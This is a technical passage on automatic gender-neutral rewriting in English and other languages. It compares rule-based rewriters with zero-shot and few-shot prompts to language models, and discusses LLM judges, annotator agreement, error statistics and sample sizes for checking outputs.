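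Scoring machine output is harder. The researchers also tested GPT-4o on 1,080 Italian translations by GPT-4 that experts had labelled. With the phrase-first prompt and the text alone, GPT-4o recognised 93.78% of the translations that experts had labelled neutral (its recall), and experts agreed with 81.17% of its "neutral" verdicts (its precision). Together with the experts' totals, these percentages imply the following counts.

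| | GPT-4o: neutral | GPT-4o: gendered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: neutral | 694 | 46 | 740 |
| Experts: not fully neutral | 161 | 179 | 340 |
| Total | 855 | 225 | 1,080 |

GPT-4o's labels matched the experts' on 81% of the translations, compared with 69% if every translation had been labelled neutral. More seriously, GPT-4o labelled as neutral 161 of the 340 translations (47%) that still contained gendered wording. By its labels, 79% of the translations were neutral, when the true figure was 69%.

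The judge is probably much stricter with sentences that a model has left unchanged. Piergentili and colleagues used the same judge and prompt to score Italian rewrites, and one system scored 20% for neutrality. That would be impossible if the judge passed 47% of gendered sentences of every kind. The 340 failures in the table include translations that the experts had considered partly neutral, and a single gendered word among several neutral phrases is easier to overlook. If so, the judge's scores are too high for systems that remove most, but not all, gendered words.

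Savoldi and colleagues reported better agreement with human labels using a version of the prompt that includes the source text. GPT-4o's verdicts matched the labels on 92% of 1,000 machine translations. The best open-weight alternative, Qwen 2.5 72B, was about seven points behind. However, researchers can keep using the same version of Qwen, while OpenAI can change or withdraw GPT-4o, which would make old scores impossible to reproduce.

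This kind of judge measures only neutrality, however accurate it is. It gives the same verdict whether a sentence has one gendered word or five. It also treats neutral wording as acceptable even where gender matters, as in a sentence about men having more heart attacks. Piergentili and colleagues acknowledge this problem but found that such sentences made up less than 3% of their data. The expert labels are similarly limited. They come from *A Prompt Response to the Demand for Automatic Gender-Neutral Translation* (2024), in which annotators were told to judge only the parts of each sentence that needed neutralising, so a translation could lose a clause elsewhere and still get a good label.

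A judge prompt can also check whether meaning is preserved. *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning* (2025) includes one for translations into Polish. The judge compares the translation with a reference and must list every omission, addition and distortion of meaning, as well as problems with style and gender-inclusive forms. It must quote the relevant fragments for each problem before scoring each criterion from 1 to 5. An editor can then check the judge's evidence, but the list of errors still needs testing against people's judgements.

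### How far people agree about meaning

Human judgment is the standard for all these measures, but people agree less about meaning than about gender. In *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models*, two annotators checked about 200 English sentences that small open-weight models had rewritten as masculine, feminine or neutral. With ordinary prompting, one annotator found that 98.0% of the rewrites preserved the overall idea, and the other found that 93.4% did. They agreed on 95.5% of the rewrites.

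Annotators can agree on most rewrites and still disagree about which ones failed. The percentages imply that one annotator rejected about 4 rewrites and the other about 13, including the same 4. They agreed more closely on whether the rewrite had the requested gender, rejecting about 29 and 26, with 26 in common. The researchers also tested a method that switches off some of the model's internal units. For those rewrites, one annotator found no changes of meaning and the other found about 28. Their agreement was still 85.9%, because neither found a change of meaning in the remaining rewrites.

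Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by comparing the observed disagreement *D*ₒ with the disagreement *D*ₑ that would arise by chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Alpha, a measure of agreement between annotators, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, reported an alpha of 0.450 for a task close to judging faithfulness. They used GPT-4 to reword people's requests to chat models, adding or removing features such as "maybe" and "isn't it?". Three annotators then rated 60 pairs of requests on a five-point scale, from fundamentally different to identical in what they asked for. The researchers excluded a fourth annotator's ratings because that annotator had misunderstood the instructions.

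By majority vote, raters judged that 57 of the 60 rewordings kept the same task, although agreement between individual raters was low (alpha = 0.450). Of the 180 individual ratings, 98 were "identical" and 43 were "very similar", so much of the disagreement may have been about degree. The low agreement is a reason not to rely on one person's rating of faithfulness. However, the result does not show how well people would agree about gender-neutral rewrites, because these rewordings changed register (the level of formality and directness) rather than gender, and keeping the same task is a looser requirement than keeping the same meaning.

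### From sentences to documents

Most studies report accuracy per sentence, but most users want a whole document to be right. If each sentence has a probability *p* of being correct and errors are independent, a document of *n* sentences is entirely correct with probability *pⁿ*. Rarrick and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 Turbo's exact-match accuracy on the pronoun-only sentences translated from Turkish was 97.24% with a zero-shot prompt and 98.90% with a few-shot prompt. The table shows the probability that documents of different lengths are entirely correct at these rates and at a hypothetical 99.90%.

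| Accuracy per sentence | 10 sentences | 40 sentences | 100 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.24% | 76% | 33% | 6% |
| 98.90% | 90% | 64% | 33% |
| 99.90% | 99% | 96% | 90% |

Raising accuracy per sentence by less than two percentage points nearly doubles the chance that a 40-sentence document needs no correction. For that chance to reach 95%, accuracy per sentence must be about 99.87%.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. Rarrick and colleagues found more errors in the Finnish data, which they attributed to its longer sentences, and a document with one long sentence often has others. If errors cluster in certain documents, more documents are error-free at the same average accuracy. Suppose that half of all documents never produce an error, while the rest have an accuracy of 94.48% per sentence. The average is still 97.24%, but 55% of 40-sentence documents are error-free instead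 of 33%. A typical document in the error-prone half has about two errors.

Exact match counts harmless differences, such as "older than me", as errors, so an editor may accept a larger share of documents than calculated. But the test sentences contain no gendered nouns, which are harder to rewrite than pronouns, so the share may be lower for documents that include them.

### How many sentences to check

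Anyone planning to use a prompt on a large collection can check a random sample of its outputs by hand. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* independent sentences is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

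If a check of 100 sentences finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at a 95% confidence level. At that rate, only 30% of 40-sentence documents would be entirely correct. Finding no errors in 300 sentences lowers the limit to 1%. To show with the same confidence that 95% of 40-sentence documents will be flawless, someone would have to check about 2,300 sentences without finding an error.

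A sample with a few errors is just as imprecise. Five errors in 200 sentences suggests a rate of 2.5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8% to 5.7%. Small samples are particularly bad for choosing between prompts. At the two GPT-3.5 Turbo accuracies above, 100 sentences would average 2.8 errors with one prompt and 1.1 with the other, a gap that chance could easily produce or reverse. Detecting the difference four times out of five takes roughly 1,100 sentences per prompt. Running both prompts on the same sentences usually reduces that number, because neither prompt gets an easier sample.

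The sample should come from the documents that the prompt will handle, including sentences that need no change. If a language model screens the outputs first, people should also check some of those it passed. In the Italian test above, nearly one in five of the translations that GPT-4o labelled neutral were not (161 of 855).

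## How rule-based rewriters work

A programmer can list in advance most of the words that change in an English gender-neutral rewrite. Sun and colleagues built their rewriter around this fact. The rewriter uses search patterns for words that always change in the same way, a parser to find the verbs that must change with them, and a language model to choose between "their" and "them".

### One sentence, step by step

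One of the paper's examples is "Does she know what happened to her friend?" The search patterns turn every "he" and "she" into "they". They also replace about a dozen nouns, such as "weatherman", which becomes "weather reporter", but the example contains none of these nouns.

The program then uses spaCy, a free language-processing library, to build a parse tree, which records how the sentence's words depend on one another. It looks for verbs that had "he" or "she" as their subject and makes them plural. "She" is the subject of "know", and "does" is the auxiliary that agrees with "she", so "does" becomes "do". "Happened" stays as it is because its subject is "what".

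That leaves "her", which could become "their" or "them". The program writes out both versions and scores them with GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The score is perplexity, which is low when the model finds a text probable. For a sentence of *n* tokens, *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

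The program keeps the version with the lowest perplexity.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Original | Does she know what happened to her friend? |
| Search patterns | Does *they* know what happened to her friend? |
| Parser and verb rules | *Do* they know what happened to her friend? |
| First candidate | Do they know what happened to *their* friend? |
| Second candidate | Do they know what happened to *them* friend? |
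| Lower perplexity | Do they know what happened to their friend? |

Scoring the whole sentence is important because "them" could easily be the more likely word after "what happened to". For example, GPT-2 might give "them" a probability of 0.3 and "their" only 0.1. The next word, "friend", might have a probability of 0.05 after "their" but 0.00001 after "them". Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.005 for "their friend" and 0.000003 for "them friend", so the correct version scores much higher.

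### How accurate the rules are

Sun and colleagues tested their rules on 500 sentence pairs, drawn equally from Twitter, Reddit, news articles, film quotes and jokes. Half the sentences from each source had masculine pronouns and half had feminine ones, so a program could not score well by handling only one gender. They also tested a neural model they had trained on the rules' output.

| Output | Word error rate | BLEU |
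|---|---|---|
| Original sentences, unchanged | 12.40% | 90.32 |
| Rules | 0.63% | 99.63 |
| Model trained on the rules' output | 0.99% | 99.44 |

The rules eliminated about 95% of the difference between the originals and the reference rewrites. Nearly three-quarters of the remaining mistakes involved pronouns or verbs. For example, the rules produced "They sing in the shower and dances in the dark" because the parser had not connected "dances" with "she". The rules made more mistakes on feminine sentences than on masculine ones, partly because GPT-2 sometimes selected the wrong replacement for "her".

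The rules did about as well on sentences that Sun and colleagues did not choose. Rarrick and colleagues ran them on the pronoun-only sentences in GATE X-E, as a comparison for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and found word error rates of 0.53% to 0.65% across the four source languages. Exact-match accuracy was between 94.4% and 96.2%, so even in the best case about one sentence in 26 differed from its reference.

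### The NeuTral Rewriter

Sun and colleagues use a parser for verbs and a language model for ambiguous pronouns. *NeuTral Rewriter*, also from 2021, instead uses grammatical analysis for pronouns and a separate grammar checker for verbs.

A program called Stanza first labels each word's part of speech and its role in the sentence, which determines whether "her" becomes "their" or "them". Replacing the pronouns would turn the example sentence into "Does they know what happened to their friend?" LanguageTool, an open-source grammar checker, is then meant to correct "does" to "do".

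The noun list has 91 entries, including plurals and spelling variants. It replaces "headmaster" with "principal", "mankind" with "humankind" and "waitress" with "server".

The grammar checker saves the programmer from writing verb rules, but it can also correct mistakes that have nothing to do with gender. Many writers would welcome these corrections, but they count as unneeded edits under the definition used here and would be wrong in a quotation.

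The NeuTral Rewriter also has a neural version, trained on 2.26 million Reddit sentences that the rules had rewritten. The word error rate was no higher than 0.18% on any of the three test sets: film and television subtitles, Reddit posts, and WinoBias+, a large set of artificial sentences about people in various occupations.

In *Exploiting Biased Models to De-bias Text*, Amrhein, Schottmann and colleagues (2023) later got higher figures for the subtitles and the Reddit posts. They noticed that the reference rewrites included grammar corrections unrelated to gender, so they removed these corrections, fixed occasional annotation errors and scored the neural version's output again.

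| Test set | Sentence pairs | Word error rate, unchanged originals | Word error rate, neural version |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSubtitles | 500 | 14.03% | 0.43% |
| Reddit | 500 | 10.85% | 0.75% |
| WinoBias+ | 3,167 | 8.70% | 0.09% |

The neural version had learned from the rules' output to correct grammar, so it lost points under the stricter references. The later figures, which are still below 1%, are the better guide for anyone who wants a rewriter to change only gendered wording.

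### How a model can outdo the rules that trained it

Both English projects ran the rules over a large collection of text, then trained a neural model to turn each original into its rewritten version. Sun and colleagues started with 100 million Wikipedia sentences and found 15 million that mentioned a single gendered person. About 30% of their training pairs consisted of a sentence with no gendered words and an identical copy, so that the model would learn when to leave a sentence unchanged.

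A model trained like this can be more accurate than the rules because it learns the most common pattern in their output. Suppose the parser misses the second verb in 5% of sentences like "She sings in the shower and dances in the dark". The training data will then contain 19 correct rewrites of these sentences for every incorrect one, so a model that chooses the most likely output will usually write "dance". Sun and colleagues' model rewrote this sentence correctly. If the parser missed the verb in 60% of such sentences, the model would probably learn the mistake instead.

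A model can also extend a pattern to new words. Veloso, Coheur and Ribeiro (2023), in *A Rewriting Approach for Gender Inclusivity in Portuguese*, describe rules that replace gendered endings with a new neutral ending, usually "-e". The rules left "soprador de apito" ("whistle-blower") unchanged, but the model trained on their output produced "sopradore de apito", although "soprador" had not appeared in its training data. The model also learned some of the rules' mistakes, such as changing "gentil" ("kind"), which already has the same form for men and women, to "gentile".

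The evidence on whether trained models outperform rules is mixed. Doyen and Todirascu report that the neural NeuTral Rewriter had a word error rate 0.27 percentage points lower than that of its rules. Sun and colleagues' model did worse than their rules, and the two models that Doyen and Todirascu trained on the output of their own French rules also did worse than those rules.

Nearly half of the mistakes by Sun and colleagues' model involved rare tokens such as emojis, symbols and unusual spaces. In one headline it wrote "theirjob" as one word. The researchers suggest that training on clean Wikipedia text had prepared the model poorly for tweets and Reddit posts. This may also partly explain why the neural NeuTral Rewriter, which was trained on Reddit text, did better.

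Sun and colleagues also point out that pronouns and verbs accounted for less than half of the model's mistakes, compared with nearly three-quarters of the rules'. But the model made more mistakes overall, so it may have been no better than the rules at the main task. If every mistake affects the word error rate equally, pronouns and verbs contributed about 0.47 percentage points to the rate for the rules and up to 0.50 for the model.

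In Portuguese, the result depended on the type of text. Averaged over five types, the rules had a word error rate of 6.62% and the model 7.47%. The model was slightly better on literary texts and on simple sentences, but much worse on journalism (8.03%, against 4.98% for the rules). Veloso and colleagues had 25,000 sentence pairs, far fewer than either English project.

Amrhein and colleagues tried to keep the rules' mistakes out of the text that the model learns to write. They collected sentences that already contained neutral wording, reversed the rules to create gendered versions, and trained the model to turn those versions back into the originals. Any mistakes by the rules were therefore in the model's input. On the three NeuTral test sets, the model's word error rates were 0.24%, 0.40% and 0.04%, compared with 0.30%, 0.46% and 0.05% for a model trained in the usual direction with the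 same rules. The small gap suggests that, in English, the rules' mistakes do little damage to training.

### The NeuTral Rewriter on a large corpus

In *From Inclusive Language to Inclusive AI*, Bartl and Leavy used the NeuTral Rewriter on about 250 million tokens of web pages, news and Wikipedia articles. They wanted to know whether training on neutral text would reduce gender stereotypes in the vectors that many language programs use to represent words.

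Bartl and Leavy used the rule-based version of the rewriter because they had to abandon the neural one, which often turned email addresses, digits and rare words into unintelligible text. Like a chat model, a neural rewriter has to generate even the text that should stay the same, and an email address is hard to reproduce if nothing like it appeared in training. The rules avoid this problem because they never touch the address.

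The rewriting had a modest effect on the word vectors. The main bias statistic fell in all five tests of gender stereotypes, such as the association of women with childcare, but the reported effect size rose in two of them.

Rarrick and colleagues could not reproduce the neural version's published results on its own test data. They don't explain why, so the cause could be the model, the released code or their own set-up. They also could not obtain Sun and colleagues' neural model. The published scores of both neural versions are therefore weaker evidence than the scores of Sun and colleagues' rules, which Rarrick and colleagues ran on new sentences.

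### What rules guarantee

The main advantage of rules is that they leave words they don't target unchanged. Sun and colleagues' program can change only pronouns, nouns on its list and verbs that it has linked to "he" or "she". It uses a language model, GPT-2, only to choose between versions that the program has already written, so the model cannot drop a clause or replace an adjective. Adding a general grammar checker, as in the NeuTral Rewriter, weakens this guarantee.

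Rules also give the same output for the same input, as long as the software does not change. A new version of the parser may analyse some sentences differently, so anyone who needs to repeat a result should record the version of each component.

Finally, an editor can trace each change to its cause. If "chairman" becomes "chair", the noun list contains that entry, and an editor who prefers "chairperson" can change it once for all future documents. If "dances" stays singular, the parse tree shows that the program did not link it to "she". Correcting a parser, however, takes far more work than editing a list.

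### Missing words and wrong analyses

A rule-based rewriter cannot replace a noun that is missing from its list. Sun and colleagues describe their list as far from complete, and it includes "spokesman" but not "spokeswoman". Bartl and Leavy (2024), in *From Showgirls to Performers*, found "spokeswoman" 14,044 times in a sample of 200 million tokens of web text. They searched the sample for nouns that begin or end with "man", "woman", "boy" or "girl", or end with "manship" or "womanship", and eventually compiled 692 pairs of gendered and neutral terms, including plurals.

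A search pattern could not have replaced this list, because many words that end in "man" or "men" are not gendered nouns. The first results included "German", "ramen" and the surname "Zimmerman", which the researchers had to remove by hand. Most neutral versions also don't follow a single pattern. "Crewman" becomes "crew member", "huntsman" becomes "hunter" and "hitman" becomes "assassin". The search could not find words such as "waitress", so Bartl and Leavy added the NeuTral Rewriter's list to their own 692 pairs.

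Lists are even less reliable in languages where a word's form reveals less about its meaning. Amrhein and colleagues point out that German "Leiter" can mean a leader or a ladder, so a program has to work out whether it refers to a person. They also tested a rule-based German rewriter that replaces gendered forms with ones that include all genders. It could handle "Strassenbauarbeiter" ("road construction worker"), where the gendered word comes last, but not "Arbeitergesetz" ("employee legislation"), where it comes first. On some feminine forms, its word error rate was 22.22%, worse than leaving the text unchanged.

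An incorrect analysis can also cause unnecessary edits. Veloso and colleagues' Portuguese rules changed "Bom dia, senhora" ("Good morning, madam") to "Boe dia, senhore". "Bom" describes the morning and should have stayed, but a rule for adjectives linked it to the woman. The same rule works in "Fred é bonito" ("Fred is pretty"), where the adjective describes the person. Such exceptions make it hard to write rules that cover a whole language.

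### Known people and rewording

The hospital announcement shows what happens when a text requires judgement. If the parser and GPT-2 made no mistakes, Sun and colleagues' rules would turn it into this:

> The new chair will start on Monday, and they will choose their own deputy. Each nurse should give their timetable to Robin Hale before they go on leave. On Friday, Dr Maria Ortiz will present their study of why women wait longer than men for pain relief. "A good doctor listens to their patients," they told the local newspaper.

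The first sentence is correct, and "women" and "men" are unchanged because they are not on the noun list. But the rules changed a quotation and replaced the pronouns of Dr Ortiz, who asked people to call her "she". It is also unclear whether the nurse or Robin Hale is going on leave. Sun and colleagues warn that their model is unsuitable for general text and is meant only for sentences about one person.

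A rule that skips everything between quotation marks can easily protect the quotation. Keeping "she" for Dr Ortiz requires coreference resolution, which means working out which words refer to the same person. The writing-software company Grammarly has described a later rule-based pipeline that uses coreference resolution to decide which pronouns to change. Its purpose was to create training sentences containing singular "they" for a grammar corrector.

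Coreference resolution can link "her study" to Dr Ortiz, but an editor still has to specify that she wants to keep her pronouns. Bartl and Leavy ran the NeuTral Rewriter without such information on a Wikipedia sentence about a fireman called Zachary, whose gender was clear from the original. It changed "since his parents' relationship was marked by conflict, he is opposed to commitments" to "since their parents' relationship was marked by conflict, they are opposed to commitments". In the new version, the parents seem to be the ones who oppose commitments.

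Removing this kind of ambiguity usually means rewording the sentence. A programmer could write a rule that turns "before they go on leave" into "before going on leave", but that rule would not fix the sentence about Zachary, which needs a different change, such as repeating his name.

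## Zero-shot and few-shot prompts compared with rules in English

A chat model can repeat a name, such as "Zachary", to avoid an ambiguous "they" without a rule for doing so, but it can also change words that a rule-based rewriter would never change. Rarrick, Naik and colleagues (2023) tested this trade-off with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo in *Evaluating Gender Bias in the Translation of Gender-Neutral Languages into English*, and later moved the results to an appendix of *GATE X-E*.

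GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores are now outdated, but the experiment is still the best direct comparison in English because it tested a zero-shot prompt, a few-shot prompt and Sun and colleagues' rules on the same sentences.

### The GPT-3.5 Turbo experiment

The researchers used just the pronoun-only sentences, between 580 and 857 for each source language. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo only the English text, because the source text would have added no useful information.

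The test included each sentence at least twice, once with feminine pronouns and once with masculine ones. Every input therefore needed a change, so the experiment cannot measure how often a prompt alters a sentence that is already neutral.

The zero-shot prompt was 'Change all gendered pronouns to use singular "they" instead. Don't modify anything else', followed by a colon and the sentence to rewrite. The few-shot prompt began with the same instruction and gave five examples, each with one line labelled "input" and another labelled "gender neutral variant". The sentence to rewrite followed in the same format. The temperature was 0 for both prompts.

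| Source language | Exact match: rules | Exact match: zero-shot | Exact match: few-shot | Word error rate: rules | Word error rate: zero-shot | Word error rate: few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 96.16% | 97.24% | **98.90%** | 0.53% | 0.80% | **0.44%** |
| Hungarian | 96.14% | 96.58% | **97.00%** | **0.53%** | 1.27% | 1.20% |
| Finnish | 95.24% | 94.80% | **96.77%** | **0.62%** | 1.75% | 1.54% |
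| Persian | 94.43% | 95.59% | **97.84%** | **0.65%** | 1.11% | 1.01% |

The few-shot prompt had the highest exact-match accuracy in all four languages. Compared with the zero-shot prompt, it reduced the share of failed sentences by 60% for Turkish, 51% for Persian, 38% for Finnish and 12% for Hungarian. The zero-shot prompt was more accurate than the rules in Turkish, Persian and Hungarian, but less accurate in Finnish. The rules had the lowest word error rate in every language except Turkish.

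The examples may not account for all of the improvement. The few-shot prompt also labelled the input and the answer, while the zero-shot prompt put the sentence straight after the instruction. A label such as "gender neutral variant" makes it clearer what should come next, even without examples. The researchers also tried only one set of five examples in one order, so another set or order might have worked better or worse.

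### Fewer wrong sentences but more wrong words

A system can have both higher exact-match accuracy and a higher word error rate than another if it fails on fewer sentences but gets more words wrong in them. Suppose two systems each rewrite 100 sentences of ten words. The first gets one word wrong in each of four sentences, so its exact-match accuracy is 96% and its word error rate is 4 in 1,000, or 0.4%. The second fails on only two sentences, but it gets three words wrong in one and all ten in the other. Its accuracy is higher, at 98%, but so is its word error rate, at 1.3%.

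GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes failed to return a sentence. Given "He has no capacity to be a teacher", it answered "none", as if nothing needed to change. If the scoring program treats that word as the complete output, all eight words of the reference count as errors. The rules always return a full sentence and typically get only a single verb or pronoun wrong when they fail.

The published scores are enough to estimate how bad the failures were. If *A* is exact-match accuracy and *w* is the word error rate within the failed sentences alone, then

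$$\text{WER} \approx (1 - A) \times w$$

provided that failed sentences are about as long as the others. Dividing the word error rate by the share of failed sentences gives *w*.

| Source language | Rules | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 14% | 29% | 40% |
| Hungarian | 14% | 37% | 40% |
| Finnish | 13% | 34% | 48% |
| Persian | 12% | 25% | 47% |

When the rules failed, they got about one word in eight wrong, compared with nearly half the words when the few-shot prompt failed. The few-shot prompt scored best on both measures in Turkish because only 1.1% of its rewrites failed, which more than made up for the number of wrong words in each failure.

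The few-shot prompt led to fewer failures than the zero-shot prompt, but they were worse on average. This makes sense if the examples mainly prevented small mistakes, such as "they boss" for "their boss", but not lost sentences.

Exact match is the better measure of how many sentences will need attention. Word error rate is closer to measuring the amount of retyping, but it exaggerates the harm of an answer like "none", which a program can detect and replace with the original sentence.

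### Which differences are larger than chance

Some of the gaps in accuracy are below half a percentage point, and a different sample of sentences could easily have reversed them. If two systems have accuracies *A*₁ and *A*₂ on *n* sentences, the 95% margin of error for the gap between them is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{A_1(1-A_1) + A_2(1-A_2)}{n}}$$

The two versions of the paper list nearly the same four sentence counts (*n*), but the count of 857 is for Finnish in the first version and Persian in the second. The table uses the lower count for each language, which is 627 for Turkish, 590 for Finnish and 580 for the other two. Gaps are in percentage points, and those in bold exceed their margin.

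| Source language | Zero-shot minus rules | Few-shot minus zero-shot | Few-shot minus rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | +1.1 ± 2.0 | **+1.7 ± 1.5** | **+2.7 ± 1.7** |
| Hungarian | +0.4 ± 2.2 | +0.4 ± 2.0 | +0.9 ± 2.1 |
| Finnish | −0.4 ± 2.5 | +2.0 ± 2.3 | +1.5 ± 2.2 |
| Persian | +1.2 ± 2.5 | **+2.3 ± 2.0** | **+3.4 ± 2.2** |
| Average | +0.6 ± 1.1 | **+1.6 ± 1.0** | **+2.1 ± 1.0** |

There is no clear difference between the zero-shot prompt and the rules in any language or on average. The five examples in the few-shot prompt probably helped, by about 1.6 percentage points across the four languages, and account for most of its lead over the rules. In Hungarian, there is no clear difference between any of the three methods.

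These margins are probably too wide, because all the systems rewrote the same sentences and the formula counts each sentence once, even though it appeared in at least two versions. If the two versions were fully independent, the margins would shrink by about 30%. The Finnish gain from examples would then exceed its margin, but the zero-shot prompt would still be no better or worse than the rules.

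### What the five examples cover

A few-shot prompt can only demonstrate what its examples contain, and this one demonstrated some forms repeatedly and others not at all.

| Input | What changes | What it demonstrates |
|---|---|---|
| His bike is better than mine. | "His" becomes "their" | "His" before a noun |
| Jack bores me with stories about her trip. | "Her" becomes "their" | "Her" before a noun, and a name that stays |
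| He kissed him goodbye and left, never to be seen again. | "He" becomes "they", "him" becomes "them" | Subject and object pronouns, and past-tense verbs that stay |
| Is she your teacher? | "Is she" becomes "are they" | Verb agreement in a question |
| A sentence about the director Satoshi Kon's death "shortly before her 47th birthday" | "Her" becomes "their" | "Her" before a noun, with a name, a date and other details to copy |

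The fourth example clarifies the instruction most. Taken literally, "Don't modify anything else" forbids changing "is" to "are", but the example shows that verbs are an exception. The second and fifth examples pair a usually masculine name with "her", which shows that a name does not determine the pronoun and should stay even when the pronoun changes.

Three of the five examples show a possessive becoming "their". None shows "her" as an object, which is the harder case when choosing between "their" and "them". "Her" becomes "their" both times it appears, so a model that copied this pattern too closely would turn "I met her" into "I met their".

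The examples also omit reflexives such as "herself", and "his" or "hers" standing alone. The only verb that changes is "is", so the examples don't show "does" becoming "do", "has" becoming "have" or an ordinary verb such as "sings" becoming "sing". They also don't include the ambiguous "he's" or a sentence that should stay the same.

The errors partly match this coverage. When the researchers added the examples, wrong pronoun forms fell from 16 to 1 across the four languages, but verb agreement errors fell only from 13 to 11. One agreement error that Rarrick and colleagues quote is "Does they come here every week?", where the model should have changed "does" to "do". The counts are small and the experiment did not vary the examples one at a time, so the results suggest which examples to add but don't prove that adding them would work.

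### An improved set of examples

A better prompt would first correct the instruction:

> Replace each gendered pronoun with the matching form of singular "they", and make verbs agree with it. Use "themselves" for "himself" and "herself". Leave everything else exactly as it is, including mistakes. If there is no gendered pronoun, return the sentence unchanged.

Seven short examples can then cover the forms that the original five left out.

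| Input | Rewrite | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Does he know that I met her yesterday? | Do they know that I met them yesterday? | "Does" becomes "do", and the object "her" becomes "them" |
| Her manager told her to rest. | Their manager told them to rest. | Both uses of "her" in one sentence |
| His coat is here, but this scarf isn't his. | Their coat is here, but this scarf isn't theirs. | Both uses of "his", with verbs that stay singular because their subjects are the coat and the scarf |
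| She has taught herself Greek and now reads it every day. | They have taught themselves Greek and now read it every day. | A reflexive, "has", and a second verb far from its subject |
| He's late because he's missed the bus. | They're late because they've missed the bus. | Both meanings of "he's" |
| Robin says she was ill on 3 May. | Robin says they were ill on 3 May. | The name, the date and "says" stay, while "was" becomes "were" |
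| There was less people on the train today. | There was less people on the train today. | Nothing is gendered, so even the faulty grammar stays |

The second and third examples show the two uses of an ambiguous pronoun, so the model cannot match the pattern by always choosing "their". The last example shows that when nothing needs to change, the model should return the sentence itself rather than "none". It also discourages the model from correcting grammar.

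These examples cover only pronouns. For the hospital announcement, the prompt would also need the rules about nouns and known people, and matching examples. "The chairman has lost his keys" could become "The chair has lost their keys", where "has" stays because its subject is "the chair". With a rule to keep "she" for Dr Ortiz, "Dr Ortiz said she would call him back" would become "Dr Ortiz said she would call them back". This example shows that an exception for one person does not extend to others in the sentence.

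All of these sentences are short. The longer sentences in the Finnish data produced the most errors, so it would be sensible to add at least one long sentence from the documents that the prompt will be used on.

Nobody has tested this set of examples, and it could introduce new mistakes. Before using it on a large collection, an editor should run the same sample of sentences with the instruction alone and with the examples added, then read the sentences where the results differ. Rerunning the sample without a particular example would show whether that example helps.

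### Whether newer models still need examples

A brief search found no published test of a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, on gender-neutral rewriting in English. It also found no work from 2025 or 2026 that repeats the comparison above by testing a newer model on the same English sentences with and without examples in the prompt.

The nearest evidence comes from a simpler task, filling a gap with the correct pronoun. *Do They Understand Them?* (Tang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on this task in July 2025. Each item stated a person's pronouns, as in "Aamari's pronouns are xe/xem/xyr/xyrs/xemself", then gave a short text about that person with one pronoun missing. The eleven sets of pronouns were "he", "she", "they" and eight newer sets such as "xe". The table shows accuracy without and with examples.

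| Model | All pronoun sets | "They" and its forms | Reflexives in all sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.7% → 97.4% | 98.2% → 99.4% | 90.4% → 98.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96.9% → 97.2% | 99.1% → 96.3% | 94.6% → 98.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 78.1% → 92.5% | 94.2% → 98.4% | 57.2% → 92.8% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 66.9% → 73.6% | 64.4% → 79.4% | 52.0% → 65.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27.8% → 88.5% | 24.0% → 99.7% | 25.4% → 80.3% |

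The two strongest models gained less than one percentage point overall, partly because they had little room to improve, while the weaker models gained far more. The strongest models gained most on reflexives, which is a reason to include one in a rewriting prompt, although the GPT-3.5 Turbo prompt had none.

The examples may have helped DeepSeek-V3 mainly by showing it what an answer should look like, rather than by improving its grammar. Without them, it filled the gap correctly only 21% of the time when the person's pronoun was "he", which is implausibly low for a model that can write fluent English. Tang and colleagues suggest that it had seen relatively little English in training. Another possibility is that it often answered in the wrong format. In a separate test that asked for a single letter, it inferred a person's gender identity from the pronouns in a sentence with 95.1% accuracy.

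Adding examples also made some models less accurate on common pronouns. Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate on "they", and every model except DeepSeek-V3 became less accurate on "he", with GPT-4o falling from 96.3% to 93.3% and Qwen-Turbo from 88.8% to 76.3%. Perhaps examples with unusual pronouns made the models less likely to choose a common one.

Filling a gap is easier than rewriting because the model does not have to find the gendered words, change any verbs or copy the rest of the sentence, and the prompt tells it which pronouns to use. High scores therefore suggest that GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 can produce the correct forms of singular "they", but not that either model would leave the rest of a document unchanged.

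Newer models also use singular "they" without being asked for neutral wording. GPT-4o referred to "their engagement" when it restyled a post whose author was about to marry a woman called Joselyn. Kotek and colleagues note that the post did not indicate the author's gender. They selected this example as one of several successes, so it does not show how often the model uses singular "they" unprompted.

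#### Tests of actual rewriting

The few recent experiments on rewriting in English each leave out part of the comparison. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* tested its nearly zero-shot Llama-3.3-70B prompt on only 100 sentences, so the 95% confidence interval for its 96% accuracy runs from about 90% to 99% and includes every GPT-3.5 Turbo score above. The sentences and instructions also differed from those given to GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the results do not show whether Llama-3.3-70B was better.

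*IHLC at LT-EDI 2026* (Rajeev P and Jagadeeshan, 2026) describes an entry in a 2026 competition in gender-inclusive rewriting, which included English. The entry relied on fine-tuning, scored 80% and came third of nine. The paper reports no score for the same model with a prompt alone, so we can't tell how much the fine-tuning contributed.

Soundararajan and Delany (2025), in *GenWriter*, compared GPT-4o with and without example sentences, but their aim was to remove indirect signs of gender from biographies of nurses and surgeons, such as wording that is more common in descriptions of women. They left the pronouns in place. For each sentence, their program looked for a similar one about someone of the other gender, with the personal details replaced by placeholders. GPT-4o then filled in the details of the person in the original biography.

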